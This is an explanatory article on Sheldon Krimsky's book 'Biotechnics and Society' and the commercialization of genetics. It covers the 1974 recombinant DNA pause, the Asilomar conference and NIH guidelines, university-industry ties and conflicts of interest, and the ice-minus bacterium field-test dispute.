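# Sheldon Krimsky's "Biotechnics and Society" and the commercialization of genetics

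## The book and the events behind it

*Biotechnics and Society: The Rise of Industrial Genetics* is a 1991 book by Sheldon Krimsky, a physicist and philosopher by training who taught environmental policy at Tufts University in Massachusetts. It covers roughly the first ten years in which companies tried to make products by moving genes between organisms. The book describes how that industry formed and how university biologists came to have a stake in it, but gives more space to the dispute over whether anyone should release engineered organisms outdoors. It picks up after an earlier controversy, from 1973 to 1976, over the safety of the laboratory work itself.

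### Recombinant DNA and the pause of 1974

Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. The biochemist Maxine Singer described the standard experiment in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (1977). Researchers start with a vector, often a plasmid, a small ring of DNA separate from a bacterium's chromosome. An enzyme cuts the ring open and leaves "sticky" ends. The researchers cut up the foreign DNA, which can come from any species, so that its fragments have matching ends. The ends pair up, a second enzyme seals the joins, and the researchers put the new molecule into a host cell. As the host multiplies, it copies the foreign DNA too, which is why biologists speak of "cloning" a gene.

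Much of the groundwork came from Stanford's biochemistry department, where researchers had the necessary enzymes and methods by mid-1972. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, the Stanford group suspended experiments involving tumor viruses, which gave two other scientists, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, the opportunity to try the technique with nonviral material. In 1973 Cohen and Boyer built hybrid plasmids, put them into the gut bacterium *E. coli* and got the transplanted genes to work there. *Drawing on the Past to Shape the Future of Synthetic Yeast Research* counts this experiment as the first successful genetic engineering. Within about a year, researchers including Cohen and Boyer had also put frog and fruit fly DNA into bacteria.

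Scientists at a 1973 conference on nucleic acids asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards of recombinant DNA. The Stanford biochemist Paul Berg gathered a small group at MIT in April 1974, and in July *Science* published the resulting letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974). The letter asked for a pause, and its eleven signatories included Boyer and Cohen, who had the most to gain from continuing the work.

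*E. coli* commonly lives in the human intestine and exchanges genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease, so the signatories worried that new DNA might spread unpredictably from a laboratory strain. They asked colleagues everywhere to put off two types of experiment: giving bacteria new antibiotic resistance or toxin genes, and linking DNA from tumor viruses or other animal viruses to anything that copies itself in bacteria. They asked only for careful thought about experiments with other animal DNA. They also wanted the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, to set up an advisory committee, and they called for an international meeting early the next year. They acknowledged that their concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk".

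The request covered only some recombinant DNA research, though people often remember it as a moratorium on all of it, and the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes it that way. The request does seem to have worked. According to the library's history, many scientists protested, but everyone observed the pause.

### The Asilomar conference

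About 150 scientists and a few outsiders, including lawyers, attended the international meeting in February 1975 at Asilomar, on the California coast. The participants agreed that most of the work should resume under safeguards. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, wrote as their main rule that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible, starting strict and loosening as knowledge improved. They sorted experiments into four risk classes, from minimal to high. For the time being, they advised against experiments with DNA from highly dangerous microbes, experiments with toxin genes, and cultures of more than 10 liters where the organism could make something harmful.

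Two passages in the statement concern subjects Krimsky later wrote about. The organizers warned that serious problems might arise once industry, medicine and agriculture used the method on a large scale. They also admitted that little was known about how laboratory bacteria survive in the outside world, and less about whether added DNA would help or hinder them. They wrote that molecular biologists did not generally study such questions and would have to work with people who did, such as ecological microbiologists. The conference's safeguards were mostly about keeping organisms in, and the research on how they would behave outside still had to be done.

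### The NIH guidelines of 1976

The NIH set up the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC), which advised it on safety rules and on particular experiments. According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), the RAC turned the Asilomar report into formal guidelines. The NIH director, Donald Fredrickson, issued them in June 1976 after public comment. The NIH noted in *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research* that the scientists' Asilomar recommendations would have allowed work under less strict conditions. In September, about eleven weeks after the guidelines came out, the NIH published the draft of its assessment of their environmental effects, *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976).

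The NIH guidelines combined physical and biological containment. Physical containment kept organisms inside the laboratory and had four levels. P1 meant ordinary good practice in microbiology. P2 and P3 added special procedures and equipment, such as safety cabinets and rooms kept at lower air pressure than the rest of the building. P4 meant an isolated facility like those built for the most dangerous germs. Biological containment meant choosing a host and vector that would probably die, or at least fail to spread, if they escaped. At the lowest level, EK1, researchers used K12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli* that does not usually settle in the human gut, with vectors that did not move easily to other bacteria. For EK2, they had to weaken the host or vector genetically and show in laboratory tests that the inserted genes would almost never survive outside special conditions. EK3 required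 confirming this in animals, including humans or other primates.

Each experiment got a level of both kinds. The requirements were heaviest for "shotgun" experiments, in which researchers cut up all of an organism's DNA and cloned the fragments without knowing what was on them. Singer tabulated them by the source of the DNA, and a selection looks like this:

| Source of the DNA in a shotgun experiment | Required containment |
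|---|---|
| Primates (adult tissue) | P4 with EK2, or P3 with EK3 |
| Other mammals, birds | P3 with EK2 |
| Cold-blooded vertebrates (adult tissue, no toxin) | P2 with EK2 |
| Plants (no pathogen or toxin) | P2 with EK1 |
| Lowest-hazard bacteria that already exchange genes with *E. coli* | P1 with EK1 |

The ordering reflects a guess about which DNA was most dangerous. Primate DNA might carry hidden viruses able to infect people, or genes that would do something in a human body, whereas bacteria that already swap genes with *E. coli* were unlikely to yield combinations that had never occurred in nature. Researchers could drop one step on either scale if, for example, they had purified a bird gene to 99% and shown that it carried nothing harmful. The top row was stricter in practice than it looks, because by January 1977 nobody had submitted an EK3 system for approval, so adult primate DNA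 required one of the few P4 facilities. Singer, who was not a neutral observer because she had helped to organize Asilomar, called the hazards "conjectural and speculative" and gave that as the reason for setting the levels high at first.

The NIH ruled out some experiments at any level of containment. Its list kept the Asilomar exclusions and added others, including deliberate release, the intentional use of a genetically engineered organism outdoors. Singer noted that this was awkward, because some of the most useful organisms people hoped to make would work in the environment, and someone would eventually have to release them to find out whether they worked. In 1976, the NIH said that nobody should do so "at present".

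The rules were also limited in reach, because the NIH could bind only its own laboratories, its contractors and the scientists it funded. Responsibility fell first on the lead investigator, who had to estimate the hazard and state the precautions in the grant application. A biohazard committee at the investigator's institution certified the facilities, NIH reviewers checked the investigator's judgment, and unresolved disagreements could go to the RAC. By early 1977 several other federal bodies, including the National Science Foundation and the Department of Defense, had applied the same rules to their grantees. A company spending its own money did not have to follow them. Singer expected "extensive" voluntary compliance from the private sector, though the industry barely existed yet.

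### Krimsky as participant

Krimsky came to the subject from outside biology, with bachelor's and master's degrees in physics and a doctorate in philosophy from Boston University. He joined Tufts University's urban and environmental policy department in 1974, according to Tufts Now's *Remembering Sheldon Krimsky, Longtime Tufts Professor* (2022). He stayed until his death in April 2022.

Krimsky came to the subject through local politics. In 1976 he sat on a nine-member citizens' committee that advised the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, on whether and how to allow recombinant DNA work in the city. In the Center for Genetics and Society's *Remembrances of Sheldon Krimsky (1941-2022)*, the cell biologist Stuart Newman described an exchange at a National Academy of Sciences forum in March 1977. Krimsky asked a vice president of the drug company Eli Lilly whether the firm meant to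 oppose regulation. The man replied, "In industry we are used to having people stand over our shoulder," and added that academic scientists were not used to it and would not like it. Newman thought that Krimsky took the remark seriously and spent the following years watching what academic scientists did as they acquired commercial interests.

The publisher advertised *Biotechnics and Society* as offering an "insider's perspective", with some justification, since Krimsky had served on the RAC. Tufts University gives the dates as 1978 to 1981, while Newman gives 1979 to 1981; an appointment late in 1978 could explain the difference. Newman also wrongly calls him the committee's first member from outside biology. The July 1976 roster already included Emmette Redford, a professor of public affairs at the University of Texas, though he was the only such member out of fourteen. Joseph Califano,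 the cabinet secretary responsible for the NIH, later ordered the agency to add several non-scientists to the committee. The National Library of Medicine records that Berg and other scientists objected, fearing that lay members would not understand the issues. Krimsky's appointment was probably part of the change Califano ordered.

According to Newman, Krimsky was not an easy colleague. He voted against a proposal to grow tumor virus DNA in *E. coli* and petitioned for seats for labor unions. He also wanted proposals containing trade secrets, which the RAC regarded as outside its jurisdiction, to go to the federal workplace safety agency. The NIH did not give him a second term, and Newman is sure that these positions were the reason. Newman was a friend and a fellow founder of the Council for Responsible Genetics, a group critical of the industry, so his account of the motive deserves some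 caution. Krimsky knew the companies as a critic. His inside experience was of oversight, and it ended when he left the committee in 1981, before most of the decade his book covers.

Krimsky had covered the safety controversy in *Genetic Alchemy: The Social History of the Recombinant DNA Controversy*, which MIT Press published in 1982. *Biotechnics and Society* is in effect the sequel, about the technique's move from the laboratory to the market and the field.

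### What the book covers

Only one of the eleven chapters in *Biotechnics and Society* is about professors and companies, judging by the table of contents that the bookseller preigu reproduces. After an opening chapter on the cultural significance of genetics, the book has three parts, and only the first, "The Industrial Context", is mainly about business. That part has a chapter on how the biotechnology industry emerged, another on patents for engineered organisms, and the one on professors and companies, "Science and Wall Street: Academic Entrepreneurship in Biology". Readers who know Krimsky's later work may expect more about conflicts of interest, meaning situations in which a private interest could bias a professional judgment, whether or not it does. He became best known for that subject, especially after *Science in the Private Interest* (2003).

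The longest part, "Genetics and Ecology", has four chapters. Krimsky starts with the environmental uses that companies had in mind and the movement of policy "from the laboratory to the field". He then discusses the first field test, of bacteria meant to protect crops from frost, and the split between scientific disciplines over deliberate release. The publisher called this the most detailed examination of the release controversy yet. This part of the book is also the most directly connected to the events of 1975 and 1976, because the Asilomar scientists had left the ecological questions for later and the NIH had forbidden release.

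The final part, "Social Controls", begins with human genetic engineering and then covers the growing complexity of regulation. It ends with technology assessment, the organized study of a technology's likely effects, meant to inform decisions about it. Krimsky had been a consultant to the Office of Technology Assessment, which did such studies for Congress. According to the publisher's summary, he criticized the conventional role of technology assessment and proposed an alternative better suited to "an environmentally sensitive world". The summary also stresses that he was describing choices people had just made or were still making, whereas historians usually reconstruct such decisions long afterwards.

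The publisher also called the book "balanced", which is generous given Krimsky's clear position in the dispute, though a partisan can still be a careful historian. Journals in several fields covered it. Wheatcraft (1992), in *Book Review*, reviewed it for *RISK*, a journal of health, safety and environment, and the history of science journal *Isis* carried a notice, *Biotechnics and Society* (1993). The *American Journal of Alternative Agriculture* ran a review of *Biotechnics and Society* (1991). Winifred Hodge reviewed the book for *Politics and the Life Sciences* in *Biotechnics and society* (1993), two years after she gave a conference paper on the environmental release of engineered organisms.

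## How university biologists acquired commercial interests

The commercial history of recombinant DNA began before the Asilomar conference. In November 1974, four months after *Science* printed the letter asking for a pause, Stanford University applied for a patent on the basic technique, naming two of the letter's signatories, Cohen and Boyer, as inventors. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, Paul Berg, who was helping to organize Asilomar, already knew about the patent effort. So did his graduate student John Morrow, who had worked with Cohen and Boyer on cloning animal DNA.

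### The Stanford patent and Genentech

Some of Stanford's biochemists objected, and the university had to explain why it wanted to own a method that scientists had partly stopped using for safety reasons. Stanford answered that a patent would help keep the technique safe. This argument had some basis, because a patent holder can attach conditions to a licence, and a licence can bind private companies, which the NIH guidelines later could not. But there is little sign that the patent had this effect in the cloning races of the following years, including one for insulin in which university researchers breached the guidelines.

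Stuart and Ding (2006) report in *When Do Scientists Become Entrepreneurs?* that Cohen agreed to patenting only after vigorous urging from Stanford's head of technology transfer, which is the movement of publicly funded research into commercial products, usually through patents and licences. Cohen then gave up his personal share of the royalties. Boyer at first kept his, and gave it up only after the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), where he worked, began investigating industrial research on campus and many colleagues turned hostile. Stanford's three patents earned more than $250 million in fees before the last one expired in 1997.

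Such disapproval was normal in biology at the time. Georges Köhler and César Milstein, who in 1975 worked out how to make monoclonal antibodies (identical antibodies from a single line of cells), thought it improper to claim ownership of their method. A 1934 Harvard rule still required the university's members to get special permission to patent anything mainly concerned with health.

Boyer went further into business than Cohen. In 1976 he and the venture capitalist Robert Swanson founded Genentech to make drugs in engineered bacteria. Peter Lobban, a Stanford graduate student, had suggested in 1969 that cells carrying transplanted genes could produce human hormones. Boyer became a vice president and director of the company while remaining a professor at UCSF.

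### The legal changes of 1980

In June 1980 the US Supreme Court ruled five to four, in *Diamond v. Chakrabarty*, that an inventor could patent a living organism. The case concerned a bacterium that Ananda Chakrabarty had altered at General Electric to break down crude oil. He had not used recombinant DNA, but the ruling also applied to organisms made that way, so a company could now patent such an organism as well as the process for making it.

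In December 1980 Congress passed the Bayh-Dole Act, which gave universities, small businesses and non-profit organizations first claim to inventions they made with federal money. Johnson (1981), in *Biotechnology*, a briefing for Congress that she updated in July 1982, explained that the act was meant to let a university offer a company future licences in exchange for research support, even if federal money paid for some of the work. In *Combating the Funding Effect in Science* (2010), Krimsky wrote that the act and related measures encouraged a new class of professors who set up companies while keeping their academic positions.

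The act can't have started the process, since the Stanford patent, Genentech and the first big Monsanto contract all came earlier. It probably made an existing practice easier to copy. Stuart and Ding list two other causes from the same period: the Reagan administration's cuts to university research funding and the stock market's enthusiasm for Genentech and similar companies.

Universities had also taken company money before. According to a speaker quoted in the National Academies' *University-Industry Relations*, industry was their largest outside source of funds until the federal government replaced it after the Second World War. By Johnson's figures, the government paid for about 55% of university research in the mid-1950s and industry paid for 8%. By the late 1960s, the government's share was above 70% and industry's was below 3%. Biologists who trained in those years had mostly known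 public funding, and they had patented less than chemists and engineers because they had less to sell.

### The company contracts

Johnson listed more than a dozen agreements between companies and research institutions. Four of the better-known ones differed a good deal in size:

| Agreement | Year | Total value | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard and Monsanto | 1974 | $23 million over 12 years | $1.9 million |
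| Massachusetts General Hospital and Hoechst | 1981 | $50 million over 10 years | $5 million |
| Harvard Medical School and DuPont | 1981 | $6 million over 5 years | $1.2 million |
| Washington University and Monsanto | 1982 | $23.5 million over 5 years | $4.7 million |

Under the first agreement, Monsanto gave Harvard research funds, laboratory space and endowment money in return for the patent rights to a substance that might be involved in tumor growth. The second, the *Washington University Monsanto Biomedical Agreement* (1982), named academic freedom as a guiding principle. Monsanto spent about two and a half times as much per year under the second agreement as under the first, although inflation accounts for much of the difference.

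The Hoechst agreement caused the most political trouble, because the company was West German and the hospital had long depended on American public money. Hoechst got the first option on licences from work it funded. It could decline to pay for a project but could not tell the hospital what to study. The scientists could publish when they liked, as long as they told the hospital first. Albert Gore, who chaired a House subcommittee looking into the matter, asked whether industry was "skimming off the cream" of decades of taxpayer-funded work. Congress's auditors concluded that the hospital could keep Hoechst's money separate from federal money, but expected difficulties if anyone disputed who had paid for an invention.

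In October 1980 Harvard's president, Derek Bok, circulated a plan for a company that would use the university's patents. A Harvard professor and outside investors would be partners, and Harvard would hold a 10% share. Bok dropped the plan within six weeks, after heavy criticism from the faculty and elsewhere. The congressional Office of Technology Assessment described his reasons in *University/Industry Relationships*, a chapter of its 1984 report on commercial biotechnology. Bok thought the administration would see a professor who founded a company with it as a source of income, which would cast doubt on its decisions about tenure, salaries and laboratory space. The university might also acquire an interest in secrecy. Rules for individual professors would not remove these conflicts of interest, because they were the university's own.

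### Why the founders stayed in their universities

Most leading molecular biologists who started or advised companies stayed at their universities, partly because of how people learn new laboratory techniques. Zucker, Darby and Armstrong (2001), in *Commercializing Knowledge*, argued that much of the knowledge behind a breakthrough is tacit, meaning that nobody has yet written it down in a form others can use, so newcomers have to work alongside someone who has it. They noted that 81% of new authors in GenBank, a database of gene sequences, first appeared there on a paper with an experienced author. A company therefore needed the discoverer's time in the laboratory, and discoverers were mostly willing to teach only as part of research they were already doing. Zucker and colleagues found that most of the top scientists working with companies "wear two hats", as a professor and as a leader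 or laboratory head at a firm.

A professorship also helped biologists raise money. According to Stuart and Ding, only prominent scientists at prestigious universities could attract investors in the early years. Most universities allowed consulting and relied on professors to police themselves. In 1981, Harvard's faculty council recommended rules that would have required professors to report outside commitments and limit them to 20% of their time. A biologist could start a company without giving up a laboratory, students or federal grants, so most would have had little reason to leave the university.

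A few biologists did have to choose between their university commitments and their companies. Walter Gilbert, who had won a Nobel Prize in 1980, announced that he would resign from Harvard in 1982 rather than give up his position at Biogen, which he had helped found. Raymond Valentine, a plant geneticist at the University of California, Davis, helped negotiate a $2.5 million grant from Allied Chemical while he was setting up his own company, Calgene. Allied then bought 20% of Calgene, and Valentine withdrew from the grant.

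### Counting the ties

In 1991, the year *Biotechnics and Society* came out, Krimsky, James Ennis and Robert Weissman published a systematic count of academic scientists with formal ties to biotechnology companies. A formal tie meant a recorded role such as founder, officer, director, adviser or major shareholder. They looked at 889 companies between 1985 and 1988 and found 832 scientists with at least one tie. Of the 359 biomedical scientists and geneticists in the National Academy of Sciences, the most prestigious scientific body in the United States, at least 37% (about 133 people) had a formal tie.

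The three authors believed their count was too low, and they were very likely right. It comes to less than one academic scientist per company, which is implausibly low for an industry that grew out of university laboratories. Companies that had not sold shares to the public did not have to publish the names of their advisers, and ordinary consulting, one of the most common arrangements, usually left no public record.

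The share among ordinary biology faculty was almost certainly lower than 37%. Stuart and Ding followed the careers of about 6,000 academic life scientists and found that commercial work began among the scientific elite and spread through it, so the academy's members were the people most likely to have a company by the late 1980s.

In 1996, five years after the book, Krimsky and three colleagues studied the financial interests of scientists who published research. Scientific American's *The Ties That Bind* describes the method. They took 789 articles that scientists in Massachusetts had published in 14 leading journals in 1992 and checked whether the lead authors had a financial interest. Authors met the definition if they sat on a company's scientific advisory board, were directors or major shareholders of a company in a related business, or were inventors on a related patent or patent application.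 In 267 articles, or 34%, at least one lead author had such an interest. Kreeger reports in *Studies Call Attention To Ethics Of Industry Support* that hardly any of these articles mentioned it. Only two of the 14 journals required authors to disclose financial interests in 1992.

Only 15% of the 1,105 authors had an interest. The share of articles is higher because an article counted if even one of its authors had an interest, and some of these authors published several articles. The figures may overstate how common commercial interests were among scientists generally, because Massachusetts has an unusual concentration of biomedical companies and an inventor on a patent application may never earn anything from it. They may also understate it, because the researchers had no data on consulting or small shareholdings and left both out.

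### Looking for harm

These counts cannot show whether the ties changed anyone's research. The Office of Technology Assessment asked about this in interviews at six universities and 15 companies. Nearly 85% of those who answered saw no effect on how universities did research, and virtually all saw no change in its quality. Almost 85% of those with an opinion thought researchers were exchanging information about as freely as before. The office acknowledged that its sample was not representative. Many of those interviewed also took part in the arrangements they were judging, so their answers are weak evidence that the ties did no harm.

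A larger survey gave a more mixed picture. For *University-industry research relationships in biotechnology* (1986), Blumenthal, Gluck and colleagues questioned more than 1,200 faculty members at 40 major American universities. Biotechnology researchers with industrial support published more, patented more, did more administrative and professional work and earned more than colleagues without it. They were also much more likely to say that their research had produced trade secrets and that commercial considerations had affected their choice of projects. Blumenthal and colleagues warned that their data did not establish causation. Companies may have picked the most productive researchers, and those already drawn to applied problems may have been more likely to seek company money. The productivity figures are therefore poor evidence that industrial support made anyone a better scientist. The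 findings on secrecy are a little harder to explain away, because the respondents were describing what had happened to their own work, but the survey can't show how much more open the same people would have been without industrial support.

The team also surveyed companies, and reported in *Industrial support of university research in biotechnology* that nearly half of biotechnology firms funded university research in 1984. The research they funded produced more patent applications per dollar than the companies' other research. Powledge's *Student-Faculty Ties Examined* described a 1985 survey of almost 700 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. Most thought the benefits of industry support outweighed the risks, and a little over a third of those surveyed were receiving such support.

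Blumenthal's later surveys, which postdate the book, supply some of the missing evidence. In a faculty survey published in 1996, researchers with company funds again published more articles, but the advantage did not hold for those who got more than two-thirds of their research support from industry. Scientific American reported that in his survey of 210 life-science companies, published the same year, 58% required researchers to hold back patentable results for at least six months, whereas the NIH normally allowed one or two months for filing a patent. This is the clearest evidence of harm in any of the surveys, because it concerns what companies demanded rather than how professors felt. But a delay of several months is much less serious than a false result.

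### Did the norms change?

Krimsky's larger argument was that commercial ties were replacing biologists' norms of proper behavior with new ones. He restated it in *The Profit of Scientific Discovery and Its Normative Implications* (1999), which cites the book. The usual account of the old norms comes from the sociologist Robert Merton, who held that scientists share their findings freely, set aside personal gain and subject every claim to organized doubt. In the 1980s Krimsky noticed academic scientists using phrases such as "limited secrecy", which made a practice they had once condemned sound respectable.

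Stuart and Ding's results support Krimsky's claim that scientists' attitudes toward commerce changed. Scientists were more likely to found or advise a company if their coauthors or department colleagues had already done so, especially if those colleagues were eminent. Over time the gap in standing between entrepreneurs and other scientists narrowed. The sociologist Henry Etzkowitz found the same shift in interviews he conducted from the early 1980s to the early 1990s, as opposition gave way to reluctant tolerance and then acceptance. Stuart and Ding cautioned that they could not always tell from their data whether colleagues with companies influenced others by example or by introducing them to investors. They also noted that sociologists had been documenting scientists' failure to live up to Merton's norms since the 1960s, so biologists had not fully met that ideal even before the decline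 Krimsky described.

Scientists' views of commerce also varied more than talk of new norms implies. Owen-Smith and Powell (2001), in *Careers and Contradictions*, interviewed more than 80 scientists at two universities and sorted their views by whether they thought commerce threatened academic science and whether they thought the two were still separate worlds. "Old school" professors answered yes to both and usually avoided patents, while "new school" professors answered no to both. "Engaged traditionalists" thought the two worlds were separate and consulted on the side without much worry. "Reluctant entrepreneurs", who fit a simple story of corruption least well, considered commerce a threat but took out patents through their universities to keep companies from restricting their research. The interviews favored very successful scientists, so they cannot show how common each view was, but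 all four views persisted about 25 years after Genentech was founded.

*Nature* objected more bluntly in a February 1997 editorial responding to Krimsky's study of articles. It warned against "financial correctness" and declined to require disclosure. The editors assumed that nearly every good paper of biotechnological relevance from the American coasts had an author with a financial interest, and asked, "but what of it?" They argued that the measurements were the same either way and that Krimsky had found no fraud. Krimsky replied that *Nature* was naive to think that science operated outside a social context.

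*Nature* was right about what the 1996 study could prove. Its case for keeping readers uninformed was much weaker, since disclosure takes little effort and readers can't allow for an interest they don't know about. Most journals eventually sided with Krimsky. In his own surveys, the share of science and medical journals with a policy on authors' conflicts of interest rose from 16% in 1997 to about 85% in 2009. By then researchers in several fields had also found what he called a "funding effect": studies paid for by companies tend to favor the companies' interests. One of his examples was research on nicotine and mental performance, where scientists with tobacco money typically reported improvements and other scientists' results were more evenly split. These findings partly answer *Nature*, but one would most expect bias in studies that judge a sponsor's product. They are weaker evidence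 of bias in a molecular biologist's research on how a gene functions.

### Useful products and independent critics

Some of the industry ties that critics objected to also helped produce new medicines. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT with company interests of his own, defended such ties against Krimsky in a debate that *Nature* published in January 1980. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Sheldon Krimsky on Conflicts of Interest in Science* quotes Baltimore as saying that such a "symbiosis" had served both universities and the chemical industry well. Zucker and colleagues later found evidence of something similar in biotechnology. They identified 327 "star" scientists by their gene-sequence discoveries and counted the papers that stars wrote with company scientists. Companies with more of these papers tended to have more patents, more products in development and on the market, and more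 employees. Stars who lived nearby but did not work with the company brought no consistent benefit, which suggests that the collaboration itself mattered. Good companies may also have found it easier to recruit stars, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

Krimsky also worried about who would be left to give disinterested advice. He traced the concern partly to an episode from about 1979, when his students at Tufts were studying a contaminated site in Acton, Massachusetts. An executive of the chemical company W. R. Grace asked the university's president to stop the report, and the president refused. Tufts Journal's *Science for sale* reports that Krimsky wondered what would have happened if Grace had already had a foothold at Tufts. In *Without Promoting Conflicts Of Interest?*, he pointed out that every regulatory agency depends on outside experts, and asked readers to imagine a country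 in which the nuclear industry paid every academic nuclear scientist.

By 1980, a biologist's commercial ties had already given opponents a reason to dismiss his scientific views. In the Chakrabarty litigation, someone cited Gilbert's views on the safety of recombinant DNA, and the government's lawyer answered that his role at Biogen made him "hardly an impartial observer". Gilbert may still have been entirely correct about the safety question.

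Biology was probably still some way from Krimsky's nuclear example, judging by his numbers. Of the academy's 359 biomedical scientists and geneticists, 133 had formal ties to companies and 226 had none on record, although some of those 226 must have been consultants. Experts without ties would have been scarcer on particular subjects, where an agency might need one of a dozen people who knew a technique well, because companies most wanted to hire those same people.

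## How oversight changed as genetics moved into industry and the open air

Laboratory rules for genetic engineering loosened as the industry grew, which companies welcomed, but companies faced more oversight outdoors than before. The common summary of this period, that commerce weakened oversight, leaves out this increase. The NIH's 1976 ban on deliberate release did not bind private firms. Ten years later, a firm needed a federal permit for such a release and might also face a lawsuit and a hostile county board.

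### Voluntary compliance

The NIH's main penalty was to withhold grants, which was no threat to a company that took no NIH money. When the NIH asked the drug industry's trade association for voluntary compliance in 1976, the response was unenthusiastic. According to *Private knowledge and public policy* (1993), a draft proposal for a history of the industry, a spokesman for Upjohn feared "another wave of bureaucratic intervention". Eli Lilly's spokesman said the company would ignore the guidelines where it felt it could guarantee safety itself.

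In January 1980 the NIH added a section for companies to its guidelines. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Impacts of Applied Genetics* (1981), a company set up its own biosafety committee, as a university did, and registered its projects with the NIH. Before registering, it could ask officials whether freedom-of-information law would force them to release its papers, and take the papers back if so. For cultures above 10 liters, which most commercial products would need, the company had to apply for approval. The RAC then checked in closed session that the DNA was well characterized and carried no harmful sequences. From September 1980 the company only had to name the containment level it would use, and its own committee decided whether the plant met it.

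The RAC was poorly equipped for this job. It began reviewing large-scale production in September 1979 but had no expert in industrial fermentation until January 1981. Some members objected to secrecy and stayed away from the closed sessions. Patricia King, a lawyer on the committee, called voluntary compliance "the worst of all possible worlds", because the RAC was approving projects it had no authority over. In May 1979, while Krimsky was a member, the committee voted nine to six, with six abstentions, in favor of mandatory compliance, but Califano, the cabinet secretary, kept it voluntary.

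Companies still had reasons to follow the guidelines. A court hearing a negligence suit would probably have treated them as the standard of care, and firms wanted to avoid giving Congress a reason to legislate. Drug companies already took similar precautions to keep their products clean. The Office of Technology Assessment found no evidence that any company had broken the rules, but this is only mildly reassuring because hardly anyone was in a position to check.

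### The breach in the insulin race

The best-documented violation happened at a university, where the guidelines did apply. The historian Doogab Yi describes it in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. In January 1977 Axel Ullrich, a postdoctoral researcher in Howard Goodman's laboratory at UCSF, began cloning the rat insulin gene in a plasmid called pBR322. He believed the plasmid was "approved", but the NIH had not yet certified it for use. The team discovered the problem on February 4 but kept working with the clones and showed that one contained insulin sequences. They eventually destroyed the clones.

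Goodman's group then published the result in *Science*, reporting that it had used a different, certified plasmid. Some people doubted this account because the group finished the experiment only three weeks after the NIH certified that plasmid. The breach came out through a rumor, which led the university to investigate. A writer who spent three months in Boyer's laboratory at UCSF around this time reported that among the young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

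It is hard to say how much commerce was to blame for this. The researchers were competing for scientific credit as well as for a valuable product, and scientists cut corners to beat rivals long before they had companies. The incident does show that binding rules were not enough when the local committee and the NIH depended on researchers to report themselves.

At his company, Genentech, Boyer wanted to avoid the P4 laboratory required for cloning the natural human gene, so in February 1977 he arranged for chemists at the City of Hope hospital in southern California to build an insulin gene from scratch. A synthetic gene had none of the unknown sequences that made the guidelines strict about natural animal DNA. By September 1978 the collaborators had made insulin in bacteria. Arthur Riggs, one of the City of Hope scientists, later said that the safety controversy had influenced the change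 of plan. Yi argues that without Asilomar someone else might have made insulin in bacteria first.

### Why the NIH relaxed its rules

The NIH made major revisions to its guidelines in 1978 and 1980, with smaller ones in between. By early 1981, researchers could do about 85% of permitted experiments at the lowest containment levels. The NIH also gave up most of its monitoring. In 1976, both a local committee and an NIH office had to review every experiment before it began. The 1978 revision ended advance review by the NIH office for most experiments. Under the November 1980 revision, about 97% of experiments needed no federal registration or review. In 1982, the RAC rejected a proposal from David Baltimore and Allan Campbell to make the guidelines entirely voluntary, but the NIH loosened them again that year.

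The usual scientific explanation is that researchers had overestimated the hazards. In 1977 biologists discovered introns, stretches within animal genes that a cell has to cut out of its working copy before it can make a protein. Bacteria lack the machinery to do this, so a natural animal gene that ended up in *E. coli* was unlikely to produce anything. In 1979 NIH scientists reported that the DNA of a mouse tumor virus, when put into *E. coli*, was far less infectious to mice than the virus itself. Decades of later laboratory work have not produced the epidemics people feared in 1974. This is probably the strongest evidence that the first rules were too strict, but officials in 1978 did not have it.

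The historian Susan Wright gave the main political explanation in *Molecular Politics* (1994). She argued that scientists remained uncertain about the hazards throughout, so the evidence alone could not have settled the policy. In her view, academic researchers and the new industry both wanted fewer controls, and governments worried about losing out to foreign competitors. The bookseller Booktopia lists her chapter on 1979 with the subtitle "From Prevention to Crisis Intervention". Wright also compared the United States with Britain, where officials had access to the same science but the advisory committee included trade union representatives. British policy differed from American policy until about 1978, after which concern about competition outweighed the unions' reservations.

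There is less evidence that the guidelines hurt American companies. The Office of Technology Assessment called the information "scanty", though it knew of two European groups that got about a year's head start on cloning hepatitis B virus while the NIH prohibited that work. Some European companies could also use bacteria that were off limits in the United States, and some drug companies lost time building better containment. But officials may well have acted on the fear of falling behind without much proof that it was happening.

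The two explanations are compatible. The discovery of introns was a good reason to lower containment for animal genes, regardless of who stood to profit, but a weaker reason to stop collecting the records that let the NIH spot violations and compare how local committees applied the rules. Political pressure and the NIH's dislike of acting as a regulator probably explain more of that change. Much of the pressure came from academic scientists who wanted to get on with their experiments, and who in 1978 far outnumbered those in the biotechnology industry.

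Some critics thought the debate over laboratory safety had ended too early. Krimsky helped prepare a 1985 issue of the magazine Science for the People in which Ross Feldberg wrote that the topic was officially "dead." By then the main argument was about releasing organisms outdoors.

### The ice-minus bacterium

Water on a plant can stay liquid a few degrees below freezing unless something gives ice crystals a place to form. The common leaf bacterium *Pseudomonas syringae* makes a protein that does this, so it causes frost damage on nights when a plant might otherwise be unharmed. Steven Lindow and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, deleted the gene for this protein. The altered strain, known as "ice-minus", did not promote ice until the temperature fell to about 27°F (−3°C) or lower. The researchers hoped to spray it on crops early so that it would occupy the leaves and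 keep the ordinary bacteria off. The company Advanced Genetic Sciences planned to sell it.

The RAC reviewed the university's proposed field test, and the NIH approved it in 1983. The activist Jeremy Rifkin's Foundation on Economic Trends then sued, arguing that the NIH had not assessed the environmental effects as federal law required. In May 1984 a federal judge blocked the test. An appeals court upheld that part of his order the next year but let the NIH continue considering other releases. Because the company did not need the NIH's permission, the lawsuit drew attention to the gap in the guidelines.

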